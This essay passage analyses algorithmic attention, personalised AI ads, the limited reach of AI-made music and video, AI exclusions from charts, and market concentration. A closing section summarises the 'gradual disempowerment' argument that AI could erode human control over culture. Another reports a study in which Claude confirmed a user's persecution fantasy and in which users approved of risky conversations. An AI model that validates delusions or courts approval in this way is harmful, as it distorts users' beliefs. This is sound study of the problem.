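A platform may deliberately concentrate attention to give creators a reason to work. The latest version of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns money from ads. The platform can direct each minute of attention to an ad, which brings in money immediately, or to a creator, who will work harder for a larger audience. Better content then keeps people on the platform, where they see more ads.

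In the model, a creator's quality is ability times effort, and the creator's payoff is the value of the attention received minus the effort. Suppose the platform wants videos of quality 6. A creator with ability 2 needs 3 units of effort, and one with ability 1 needs 6. If the platform must provide a million views for each unit of effort, it must give the more able creator 3 million views and the less able one 6 million.

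The most profitable algorithm leaves out the least able creators. It shows moderately able creators mainly to people interested in their subject, and the most able creators to other people as well. A football fan may see a famous cook's video because the extra audience makes the cook work harder, which pleases viewers who like cooking. In the 2025 version of the model, a creator's audience grows more than proportionally with ability and with the popularity of the subject.

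Small differences in ability can therefore produce large differences in audience without any copying or luck. The 2025 version assumes the platform observes quality perfectly, and it leaves out the test on a small group. Real platforms have to run that test, so luck can affect who receives the extra attention.

Payments can replace some of that attention. In Chen, Li and Preuss's model, under a mild assumption, a platform that can pay creators rewards those below a certain ability only with exposure. Above that level, it pays creators instead of giving them more exposure. A platform that earns more from each ad relies more on payments and shows people fewer videos outside their interests.

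The model doesn't fit AI-made content well when a platform runs its own generator, because the generator can make more clips without fame or pay. The platform would have no reason to show a cooking clip to football fans as a reward to its creator. It could show each viewer whatever suited them best, which removes one of the model's reasons for viral hits. People who run AI channels on someone else's platform still want an audience, so the model still applies to them.

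### Content made for one viewer or a small group

A recommender can only choose from existing works, but a generator could make something for a particular viewer, whose response would not depend on how other people had responded earlier. Companies have begun to try this with advertisements.

*HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes personalized titles for search ads on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It uses three language models. The first turns each ad title into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the second produces a similar summary of a user's interests from up to 500 titles they clicked. The third writes a new title from this summary, the original title and the product's selling points. An office worker and a parent might see different titles for the same vacuum cleaner.

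Writing a title for every pair of user and ad would take too much computation, so the system sorts users into 256 groups with similar interests. It predicts which groups suit an ad and writes titles only for the best matches. Douyin's usual selection system then selects either a personalized title or another one.

Personalized titles that won that selection raised the click-through rate by 1.789% over the best alternative. From a starting rate of 3%, that is about five more clicks per 10,000 showings. Across the whole test, a measure of value to advertisers rose by 0.476%. The alternatives already included AI-written titles, so the gain comes from personalization, not just from using AI.

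Dividing users into finer groups improved the titles less and less. When GPT-4.1 compared titles, even those tailored to only eight groups did far better than the advertisers' originals. Against titles for 256 groups, titles for each individual won only 5.4 percentage points more of the comparisons than they lost. These results are a language model's estimates of what users would like, so they are weaker evidence than clicks.

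The system was also only partly trained on attention. It learned users' interests from clicks, but the model that writes titles learned from examples written by another language model. A quarter of that model's titles failed an automatic check for invented facts, and Douyin filters the titles before using them. Training the title model directly on clicks might increase the gain, but it would risk the misleading content that El and Zou found.

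A newer trial extends the idea to video. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) reports that Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video company, raised advertising revenue by 5.462% with a system that predicts what a user wants and generates a matching video ad. Most of that gain came from better recommendation. The paper credits personalized video with a 1.870% gain over a strong recommender, but that figure also includes an improvement in how the system describes videos. With that improvement, revenue was up 4.460% before generation was added, so generation raised revenue by only about 1%.

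An advertising platform can count on gains like these, but they are small and come from ads that people see for a few seconds. Neither trial shows that anyone would choose a personalized song or series over one available to everyone.

### How personal can training become?

Aransentin imagined a separate optimizer for each user, but one person produces little data. Telling a 5% save rate from a 6% one takes 8,000 plays of each of two versions. Someone who watched 200 clips a day would need 80 days to supply them, and their tastes might change in the meantime. The real delay could be shorter, because viewing time gives more information per clip than a yes-or-no response and a good model can infer much from a person's history. But a system has to base most of its predictions about one person on data from similar people.

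This is another reason to work with groups, which also make hits possible again. If a platform divided its 256 million users into 256 equal groups, each would contain a million people. A song made for one group could still spread from friend to friend and become hugely popular within it.

### Does anyone want a song that nobody else knows?

Adler argued that people value some works partly because others know them, and a listener can't discuss a private song or sing it with others. In the earlier example, popularity raised a star's song from 100 points to 124, so a personalized song known to only one listener would have to score above 124 on quality alone to beat it. Personalization would have to make the song about a quarter better in that listener's opinion, far more than any of these trials achieved for ads.

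The Spotify experiment suggests that a good match can matter more than popularity when people decide what to try. One group of new podcast listeners was offered ten popular shows and another was offered ten that suited them, and the second group listened more. Similarly, Netflix estimated that a popularity list would cut engagement by 12%. But all those podcasts and films had other fans, so people gave up only some of the shared experience.

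Music Lab offers little help here, because the bands were unknown and visitors couldn't talk to each other, so popularity had no social use.

The objection is probably strongest for concerts, sports, long-running series and artists with devoted fans, and weakest for background music, short clips that people forget at once, and ads. Personalized content could take up many hours in the second group without replacing any stars. But if people spent a quarter of their viewing time on clips that nobody else saw, shared works would have to compete for the rest, and each would get fewer chances to recover from a bad start.

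## What AI-made songs and videos have achieved so far

People already make enormous numbers of AI songs that hardly anyone else hears. According to Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists*, the music-generation company Suno said in November 2025 that its users were making as many tracks every two weeks as there are in Spotify's entire catalogue. That catalogue has well over 100 million tracks, so Suno's users were making at least 7 million songs a day. Only a small fraction of them reach a streaming service, where strangers can find them and one might become a hit.

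### Half the uploads and few of the plays

Writing for the French streaming service Deezer, Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are still fraudulent, real listening to AI-generated tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

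Other services have similar figures. Fully AI-generated songs make up about a third of Apple Music's monthly uploads but get less than 0.5% of listening, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026). *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2026) estimates that AI songs earned about 0.3% of Spotify royalties in the first five months of 2026.

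These shares are a poor measure of appeal because Deezer keeps songs it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. Listeners have to search for them or follow a link. Recommendations had a large effect on viewing at Netflix, and losing them would reduce plays even for a song that people would like.

New songs also compete with decades of older ones. Suppose three quarters of all listening goes to music from before AI generators became common. If AI songs made up half of the newer music and were as popular as the rest, they would get only 12.5% of streams. The real figure is far lower, so competition from older songs explains only part of the gap.

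A new song may also have less time to find listeners than it used to. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that Deezer plans to delete tracks that nobody has played for several months, along with tracks linked to fraud.

### AI songs that nobody noticed

Many people have AI songs in their collections without knowing it. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

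The 57% figure could reflect very little listening to AI music. Someone with 500 saved songs has about a 57% chance of having at least one AI song among them even if only one in 600 of the songs people save is AI-made. But the figure shows that AI songs reach ordinary listeners on services that don't hide them. In a 2025 test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people couldn't tell which was which, so an obviously artificial sound isn't the main obstacle to a hit, though songs that sound human can still be dull.

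The official counts may also miss some of the most successful AI acts. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Deezer, Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and YouTube had not labelled well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. AI songs are also easy to disguise. Wu and colleagues altered 20 of them, for example by compressing the file or shifting the pitch, and Deezer's detector missed them all.

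### What Spotify's play counts show

Wu and colleagues used Deezer's labels to sort Spotify tracks released since January 2024 into AI-made and human-made, then compared the two groups' plays from January to May 2026. This comparison is fairer than Deezer's because both groups are recent and Spotify did not yet exclude AI acts from its recommendations.

| Plays in five months | AI songs | Human-made songs | Ratio |
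|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 4.7% | 10.5% | about 2 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.1% | 1.0% | about 10 |
| 10 million or more | 0.0002% | 0.02% | about 100 |

The study's figures imply a sample of roughly 8.5 million AI songs, of which only about 17 passed 10 million plays. A modest difference in average success can become a huge one among the biggest hits, and cumulative advantage widens it further, so these figures don't show that AI songs have only a hundredth of the appeal of human songs. The human group also includes stars with record labels behind them. If Deezer had not labelled Enlly Blue as AI when the researchers collected their data, they counted that act's songs as human.

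Even without a ban, Spotify's recommendations rarely led people from human-made songs to AI ones. AI songs made up 5.1% of the catalogue but only 1.2% of the main network of tracks linked by recommendations. In that network, 84% of human-made tracks never led to an AI track, while almost 40% of the recommendations from AI tracks led to other AI tracks. The data can't show whether AI songs got few recommendations because they had few plays, or the reverse.

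AI acts also seem to benefit less from a success. For human musicians, median daily plays per track were 16 times as high for songs released after their first big song as for songs released before it. For AI acts, they were 5 times as high. Wu and colleagues conclude that listeners are less likely to follow AI musicians to their next song, which would fit Adler's theory that audiences build up knowledge of an artist. However, they defined a big song as one in the top 1% of its own category, and the top AI songs have far fewer plays than the top human ones, so AI acts might get a smaller boost even if listeners were equally likely to follow both.

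Releasing AI songs can still be profitable. Making and distributing one can cost as little as two cents, and all the AI songs together earned about $13.4 million in the five months, an average of roughly $1.60 each. But more than nine in ten earned nothing, and only 1,632 earned over $1,000. Some of the plays may also have come from bots.

The heaviest uploaders did worst per song. Artists who released more than 30 AI tracks a month were under 3% of AI artists, but by October 2025 they were making most of the AI music. In the latest month of data, they made only 21% of the AI songs that reached 6,000 plays a month. Wu and colleagues call a song with that many plays a hit, but it earns about $200 a year.

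### The songs that broke through

The best-known success is "Rubberz", a synth-pop song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. It reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026). Listeners suspected AI from snippets he shared before the release, but he and his producer denied it. Another producer then showed how easily a song generator called Treblo could reproduce the vocals. Treblo's detection tool rated the song "very likely Treblo", and Fenix Flexin eventually admitted using AI.

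Treblo seems to have supplied most of what people hear in the song, including the singing. Fenix Flexin already had an audience as a longtime member of the group Shoreline Mafia, so people were listening to the snippets and arguing about them before the song came out. But his fame can't fully explain the song's success, since Stereogum describes it as a breakout hit for him. The song may have had unusual appeal, or the argument over its origins may have helped it, but we can't know which without rerunning the release.

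"Walk My Walk", by an AI country act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. The chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy, so a few thousand can be enough for first place. At $1.29 each, 3,000 downloads cost less than $4,000. There is no public evidence that anyone bought the position, and Breaking Rust has an audience on streaming services. Countrytown's *New Study Reveals Country Music's Highest-Earning AI Artists* includes the act among the top earners. Wu and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that the song was built on the sound of Blanco Brown, a human country artist. If so, the tool copied a style that already had an audience.

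Two successes outside the United States look stronger because they depend on streaming. AI Musicpreneur, a site for people who make music with AI, reports that a song by the Swedish AI artist Jacub passed 6 million Spotify streams and reached number one. Sweden has fewer than 11 million people, so a song can reach number one there with a much smaller audience than in the United States. AI-made songs have also entered the Top 100 on Melon, a large South Korean streaming service. Listeners can play that chart as a playlist, which probably strengthens cumulative advantage.

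In other cases, a person did much of the creative work. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, created the character Xania Monet, the first AI artist to debut on a Billboard airplay chart. Jones writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs. The act won a multimillion-dollar contract with Hallwood Media, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*.

The comedian Willonius Hatcher, who records as King Willonius, has 500 chart entries across music platforms, the most of any act in Kapwing's study. He broke through in April 2024 with "BBL Drizzy", a joke about the feud between the rappers Drake and Kendrick Lamar, which millions of people were already following. Hatcher told Vulture that he listens to each result and keeps regenerating the song until he finds something people would enjoy. He judges the songs' appeal himself, a job that a reward model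 would do by assigning scores.

The Velvet Sundown became famous in 2025 through publicity, as journalists tried to work out whether the rock band existed. It later described itself as a "synthetic music project" under human direction. Its songs appear on 163 playlists with a combined 5.6 million followers, but Kapwing found it had only about 123,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. The follower total includes people more than once if they follow several of the playlists, and most followers evidently don't play the band's songs in a given month.

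Luminate, which compiles the data behind Billboard's charts, found in *Generative AI in Entertainment 2026* (2026) that the leading AI artists drew only about as many streams as typical emerging artists.

None of these songs is known to come from a generator trained on engagement. Suno and Treblo may train their generators partly on which songs users keep, but no published account links that kind of training to a hit. The songs show that current generators can make music that large audiences will play. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could make a hit on purpose, because each is one success among millions of attempts, and people also contributed lyrics, jokes, a famous name or good musical judgment.

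### What the leading acts earned

The ten highest-earning AI music artists on Spotify made about $2.38 million from 595 million streams, and the ten highest-earning on YouTube made $3.7 million from 1.75 billion views. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* shows that the widely repeated $6.1 million figure for the ten biggest artists combines these two different top tens.

Kapwing estimated each act's revenue by multiplying its lifetime Spotify streams by $0.004 and its YouTube views by $2.12 per thousand. It did not see any financial accounts, and actual rates vary. The estimates also leave out what the acts spent on promotion.

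One channel, Cherry 葵 Nightcore, accounts for about $2 million, more than half of the YouTube total. It mostly posts sped-up remixes, which its creator says she makes with ordinary music software, although the tracks she remixes may be AI-made. BOI WHAT, with an estimated $342,400 from Spotify, is a musician who writes and performs metalcore songs and uses AI to add the voices of SpongeBob characters, which the joke depends on.

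Enlly Blue, a fictional 1950s-style blues singer, comes closer to a purely AI success. The act has earned an estimated $380,800 from 95.2 million Spotify streams, the most of any AI artist on the platform. The voice, lyrics and pictures all appear to be AI-generated, though a person may have helped with the composition and production. Kapwing calls the songs "generic but competent". Either a good generator or good luck could explain how an unknown act with competent songs reached such a large audience.

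For comparison, the streaming fraudster Michael Smith collected more than both of Kapwing's top tens put together.

### AI video

Kapwing reports that by May 2025, four of the ten most subscribed YouTube channels had AI-generated material in every video. This material could be anything from a background image to the whole video, so the figure doesn't show how much AI contributed to their popularity.

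Subscriber counts can also mislead. Masters of Prophecy, a synth-rock project that the producer James Baker makes with Suno, gained 30 million YouTube subscribers between February and June 2026. Ryan Broderick and Adam Bumas of the newsletter Garbage Day called the growth suspicious. Early on, the channel had gone from fewer than 300 subscribers to more than 100,000 in one day without posting anything new. Kapwing's earnings estimate implies about 308 million lifetime views, or fewer than nine for each of its 36.1 million followers. Baker says each song with vocals takes hours of human work on the lyrics and video.

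There is some sign that people will watch AI actors in longer stories. Barmack had earlier written about AI-produced microdramas in China, which are phone serials with very short episodes, and concluded that audiences there would watch them. However, platforms may also influence what people watch. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a report that YouTube's chief executive made managing "AI slop" a priority for 2026.

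OpenAI's Sora was the most direct test of whether people want a feed made entirely of AI video. The app passed a million downloads in less than five days in autumn 2025, even though new users needed an invitation. OpenAI withdrew it within seven months. Barmack says this was because few people wanted to watch the videos, but he gives no viewing figures, and the cost of generating so much video may have been part of the reason.

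Sora's early success shows only that people wanted to try it. Downloading an app is like playing a song in Music Lab, while returning to the app every evening is more like keeping the song. News coverage and scarce invitations could make an app popular for a few weeks even if its videos aren't worth watching for longer.

There is less evidence about Meta's Vibes. Meta told investors in October 2025 that use of Vibes was growing quickly, but a feed can grow without any of its videos becoming a hit. Neither company has described training its video generator on what viewers watched, so as far as is publicly known, neither has tried the method that Karpathy proposed.

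### Charts that leave AI songs out

In the summer of 2026, the music industry began removing AI songs from official charts, a major signal of popularity. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a group of record companies including Sony, Universal and Warner proposed rules for the charts. IFPI (2026), the recording industry's international association, adopted them on July 30. A song made with generative AI now qualifies only if the AI service is lawful and properly authorised, people made most of the song, and nothing suggests that anyone manipulated its play count.

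IFPI applied the rules to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, North and South Africa, and Southeast Asia, and is working to extend them to more than 20 others, including South Korea's Circle Chart. Melon's own chart is not on IFPI's list.

Australia's version took effect with the chart dated August 31. ARIA (2026), the country's recording industry association, excludes wholly AI-generated songs but accepts those in which AI plays a supporting role, such as backing vocals for a human singer. Songs with an AI lead vocal are ineligible, so Xania Monet's would not qualify, even though a person writes the words. ARIA relies mainly on record companies to declare their use of AI, so it might not have caught "Rubberz" while the song's makers were denying that they had used it.

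In its guidance on the change, ARIA describes the charts' purpose as "recording the consumption of human music, not AI generated music", which is narrower than listing whatever is popular. The companies behind the rules also have a commercial interest in them, since their artists compete with AI songs for chart places.

Leaving a song off a chart is like hiding its download count in Music Lab. People can still play it, and ARIA's rule doesn't affect royalties or radio, but the song loses the listeners who would have found it on the chart. How much that matters depends on how well the song is already spreading.

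If each listener to a song brings in 0.5 others on average, 0.1 of them through the chart, the simple model of sharing used earlier gives a final audience of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2 people for each original listener. Without the chart, it falls to about 1.7. If each listener brings in 0.9 others, losing the same 0.1 cuts the audience from 10 to 5. Excluding an AI song from the chart would therefore hurt it most just when it was becoming a hit. Nobody has measured the real effect, and a ban that makes the news could even bring a song some listeners.

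The rules also make later evidence harder to interpret, because from September 2026 the absence of AI songs from the Australian chart will not indicate how many Australians play them. The American charts may remain more informative. According to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026), Billboard has announced tools to identify AI-generated songs, and Luminate will start labelling them in its data.

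Labeling a song as AI-made probably doesn't help it. In Luminate's surveys, more people were uncomfortable with AI in music than comfortable with it, and net interest fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025.

Spotify's new policy could matter more than any chart because it changes which songs people come across. Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose public identity is AI-generated. It also leaves their music out of recommendations unless a listener takes a step such as following them (Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new 'AI Persona' badge*). The badge depends on who the artist appears to be, not on how they make their music (Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026)). Enlly Blue would therefore lose Spotify's recommendations, while a real rapper with an AI-made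 song could keep them.

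## Who would hold the attention: works, producers, tools or platforms

When one song becomes a hit instead of another, a musician gains or loses an audience, but the streaming service gets the listening time either way. Luck therefore limits how concentrated attention can become among producers much more than among platforms.

Luck does not prevent attention from concentrating on a few individual works. In the Music Lab experiment, showing participants the download counts made songs' success both more unequal and less predictable.

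### How many of the hits one producer can expect

Suppose a producer makes a share s of all comparable works, and each of its works is r times as likely as a rival's to become a hit. If there are N works and a rival's work has a chance h of becoming a hit, the producer expects sN × rh hits and its rivals expect (1 − s)N × h between them. Dividing the producer's hits by the total gives

expected share of hits = sr ÷ (sr + 1 − s)

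| Share of works (s) | Same hit rate as rivals (r = 1) | 6.7% higher (r = 1.067) | Twice as high (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.07% | 1.98% |
| 50% | 50% | 51.6% | 66.7% |

The middle column shows the result if AdLlama's average gain in clicks carried over fully to hits. A producer with 1% of the works would have less than 2% of the hits even if its generator doubled their hit rate. To expect half the hits, the producer would need works 99 times as likely to succeed as anyone else's.

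Luck also keeps changing which small producers do well. Suppose 100 equally good producers each make 1% of the works, and 300 works a year become hits. Each producer averages three hits a year, but the luckiest typically gets about eight. That producer can expect three again the next year. A producer that makes half of all works can expect 150 hits and will get between 133 and 167 in about 95% of years, so luck hardly affects it.

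This assumes that a hit gives its producer no lasting advantage. But successful accounts keep their followers, so some early winners will stay ahead.

The formula can also be used to estimate r from observed shares. In the study of mostly self-published novels, those with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the books and 10% of the top-selling 5%, which implies an r of about 0.44. On Spotify, AI songs were about a hundredth as likely as human-made ones to pass 10 million plays. At that rate, even if AI songs filled half the catalogue, they would make up only about 1% of the songs with more than 10 million plays. So far, AI has increased the number of works much more than it has improved each work's chance of becoming a hit.

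But those novels and songs came from many separate people. A single producer with a share like 50% would probably have to be a company that released its own generator's output on a huge scale.

### When many producers use the same tool

Netflix's researchers measured the concentration of plays with the Herfindahl index (H), which is the sum of squared shares. The same index can compare concentration at different levels. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal competitors that would produce the same index.

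Suppose 10,000 musicians have equal audiences, and 7,000 of them use song generator X, 2,000 use Y and 1,000 use Z. H is 0.0001 among musicians and 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 among tools, which is slightly more concentrated than an even split between two tools. No musician dominates, but a change to generator X could alter 70% of the music people hear.

People who use the same tool also tend to make similar things. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) lists studies that found this in writing, digital art, peer review and survey answers. One likely reason is that developers train their systems to give consistent answers however a user words a request. In Raghavan's tests, rewording a request changed a language model's answers little, while switching models could change them a lot.

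A person can gain from using AI even as the group's work becomes more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more similar. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most such research looks at people who write with some help from AI. A channel that runs almost entirely on AI, with a person stepping in at one stage, might produce more sameness or less.

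But competition encourages variety, because a producer gains little from making what everyone else makes. Raghavan models this by reducing the value of a work as more producers make the same type. In a simple version, a ballad is worth 10 and a dance track 4, and producers of the same type split its value equally. Two producers will both make ballads and get 5 each, since switching to dance would bring only 4. If a third joins them, each gets 3.3, so one will switch to dance to get 4.

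The example also shows why competition may produce too little variety. With two producers, the audience gets only ballads, worth 10 in total, even though one of each would be worth 14. Raghavan proves a more general version of both results.

To test the theory, Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Which model did best depended on how much competition it faced. Models that were worse at giving valid answers could still win some of the market by giving unusual ones.

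Copying always hurts a player in Scattergories, but it sometimes succeeds in music. Breaking Rust, for example, reportedly reached a large audience with a sound based on an existing country singer's. Competition between tools would also add less variety if every developer trained on clicks from the same audience.

The makers of the most widely used tools could influence culture without owning any hits. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that only a few companies and states have the money, computing power and data that the most advanced models need, which gives them the power to steer culture. But selling a tool doesn't give its maker the audience, since most songs made with Suno never reach strangers.

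### Creators competing for recommendations

Even if producers used different tools, they might all make the same kind of work because of what it costs to please different people. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models a platform that shows each user the work that suits them best. Producers earn one unit for each user they win, minus the cost of making the work.

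Suppose one listener cares only about melody and another only about lyrics. In the simplest version of the model, a song costs

cost = (√(melody² + lyrics²))^β

where β sets how quickly costs rise with quality. A song with one unit of melody and no lyrics costs 1. A song with one unit of each costs 1.41 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 4 if β is 4. When β is below 2, one song for both listeners is cheaper than two specialised songs, and all the producers make the same genre. When β is above 2, they specialise.

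The number of producers does not affect this threshold, so in the model a million new AI channels would not by themselves create a second genre. The outcome depends on whether AI makes it easy to be good at everything at once. If it does, producers would crowd into one genre, and Jagadeesan and colleagues show that their profits would then fall to zero. Specialised producers can stay profitable because they face less competition.

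The model leaves out luck and popularity. It also gives each producer only one work, but a generator could make one version for the listener who likes melody and another for the one who likes lyrics.

In later models, human creators compete with AI generators. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) summarises two of them. Yao and colleagues found that people and AI might coexist or come into conflict, and that in some conditions the market never settles. Taitler and Ben-Porat found that adding a generator to a platform that depends on human contributions can leave people worse off overall, much as a new road can slow everyone down by changing the routes they take.

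*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) examines whether a platform could prevent this by paying creators. In its model, once everyone has an AI generator, no creator strictly prefers to work without it under any of the payment schemes considered. Some creators are indifferent, so human work can survive, but the platform cannot keep all of it.

### How much of the audience platforms already have

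YouTube had 15.8% of the time Americans spent watching video on television sets in August 2026, according to *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026). Netflix was second among streaming services with 7.7%. A year earlier, YouTube had 13.1% and Netflix 8.7%, according to TheWrap's *YouTube, Disney, Netflix Hold Steady as Top 3 Most-Watched for August*.

Streaming took 49.6% of television time. Within streaming, YouTube therefore had about 32%, Netflix 16%, Disney 10% and Prime Video 8%, and the next five services had between 3% and 6% each. Squaring and adding these shares gives a Herfindahl index of about 0.15, as concentrated as a market of six or seven equal services. Services too small for Nielsen to list would add very little to the index.

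YouTube accounts for two thirds of that index, but its videos come from a vast number of separate channels. If each channel counted as a competitor and none had more than a tiny share of viewing, YouTube's part of the index would almost vanish. The total would fall to about 0.05, a third of what it is when YouTube counts as one platform.

Nielsen's figures leave out phones and computers, but Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026) includes viewing on them at home. People in the UK watched 267 minutes of video a day in 2025. YouTube accounted for 41 of those minutes, or 15%, while programmes from traditional broadcasters still accounted for 53%.

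YouTube is far ahead of the other video-sharing services. People spent a total of 51 minutes a day watching these services, the same as in 2024, but time spent on YouTube grew by 18%, which implies that time spent on all the others combined fell from about 16 minutes to 10.

Ofcom found that 65% of British adults streamed music at least once a month in 2026, up from 46% in 2019. The same percentage listened to live radio on a radio set, down from 81%. UK listeners still spend about a billion hours a week with radio. These figures are less informative about single companies because they don't show how streaming time divides between Spotify and its rivals.

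### Why a platform shares attention with creators

Most platforms earn money by selling part of their users' attention to advertisers. Services and channels with advertising accounted for 71.5% of American television viewing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nielsen's *Major Live Sports Events Bolster Broadcast* (2026). A platform that sells advertising can profit from any video that keeps people watching, so it does not need to predict which videos will be hits.

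A video platform needs people to keep making videos, and many of them do it for attention rather than money. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) studied two billion Reddit posts and compared users before and after one of their posts reached the top fifth for upvotes, Reddit's version of likes. Over the following month, they posted 183% more per day. The increase on TikTok was 190%, though success there can also bring money.

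The first 20 upvotes raised a person's output substantially, and the next 200 raised it only modestly more. Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which bots left AI-written comments on people's posts. Three comments led people to post 15% more, but six had no effect on average, partly because other users disliked the comments and suspected that bots had written them.

A platform can keep many creators working by giving each a small audience. In Srinivasan's model, it may profit from showing some bad posts, because attention encourages their creators to try again. The platform would still spread attention less widely than is best for users and creators together.

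A platform that replaced much of its human-made content with output from its own generator would lose this reason to share attention with small creators. One company would then run the platform, make the tool and produce a very large share of the works. Which clips became hits would still depend on luck, but the company would own most of the hits.

### The cultural argument in "Gradual Disempowerment"

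Kulveit and colleagues' worry about culture would apply even if no company reached that position. They argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because it needed people to make songs, stories and customs, pass them on and choose between them. A custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear along with their community.

AI could remove that protection by making the works, choosing what people see and becoming the one they discuss it with. If AI also did most of the economy's work, a culture that left people idle or miserable could survive, because it would no longer make a society less productive. AI could also produce and test new variants faster than people learned to resist the harmful ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence over culture, the economy and the state to reinforce each other.

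In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts the point about lost constraints but doubts the conclusion. He argues that AI may supply most culture, but people who still own most of the wealth will decide what to buy. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are thriving. He thinks slow changes give people time to respond, but considers none of these arguments conclusive.

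Culture shapes what people want to buy. Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" because people judge a cultural change using tastes it has already affected. In its strongest form, this argument would be impossible to test, since both contentment and complaint could count as evidence for it.

Davidson's reply fits books and concert tickets better than free video. A viewer of an ad-supported feed spends time, not money, and the platform responds to clicks and minutes watched, which can differ from what the viewer would choose on reflection, as the Stanford study of X suggests. Davidson also describes a similar bad outcome, in which companies sell increasingly addictive and flattering AI and most customers prefer versions that play down the danger.

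In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also organise, argue and push back, and people often resist when they feel pressured. Recent events in music support this. Within a year of the first AI chart successes, record companies had changed the rules of many charts and Spotify had cut recommendations for artists with AI-generated identities.

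But those measures target songs and artists that people can identify as AI-made, so they would do nothing about a feed that became slightly harder to stop scrolling.

### Harm without hits

Private conversations with chatbots show that AI could do harm without producing anything popular. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a fantasy of persecution.

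The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 with this problem. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderately or severely risky. Training a model only on user approval might therefore make such conversations more common.

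The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards. It was also about advice and companionship rather than entertainment. Still, a conversation could create the risk without reaching anyone but the user.

Small gains in viewing time can add up in the same way. Suppose a platform shows 10 billion clips a day, and training its generator raises the average viewing time from 20 seconds to 20.4. No viewer would notice the difference, but total viewing time would rise by 1.1 million hours a day. A hit clip with 100 million views of 20 seconds each is watched for about 560,000 hours in total, which the 2% improvement would add every 12 hours.

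The platform could rely on this gain far more than a producer can rely on a hit, and it could confirm the gain with an A/B test before changing anything for most users.

The extra hours may do no harm, since people might enjoy the clips more or watch them instead of something worse. But they might also lose sleep or see less of their friends, and a platform cannot tell which from viewing time alone. It could find out by keeping a random group of users on the old generator for several months, then asking both groups what they gave up to watch and whether they were glad they did.
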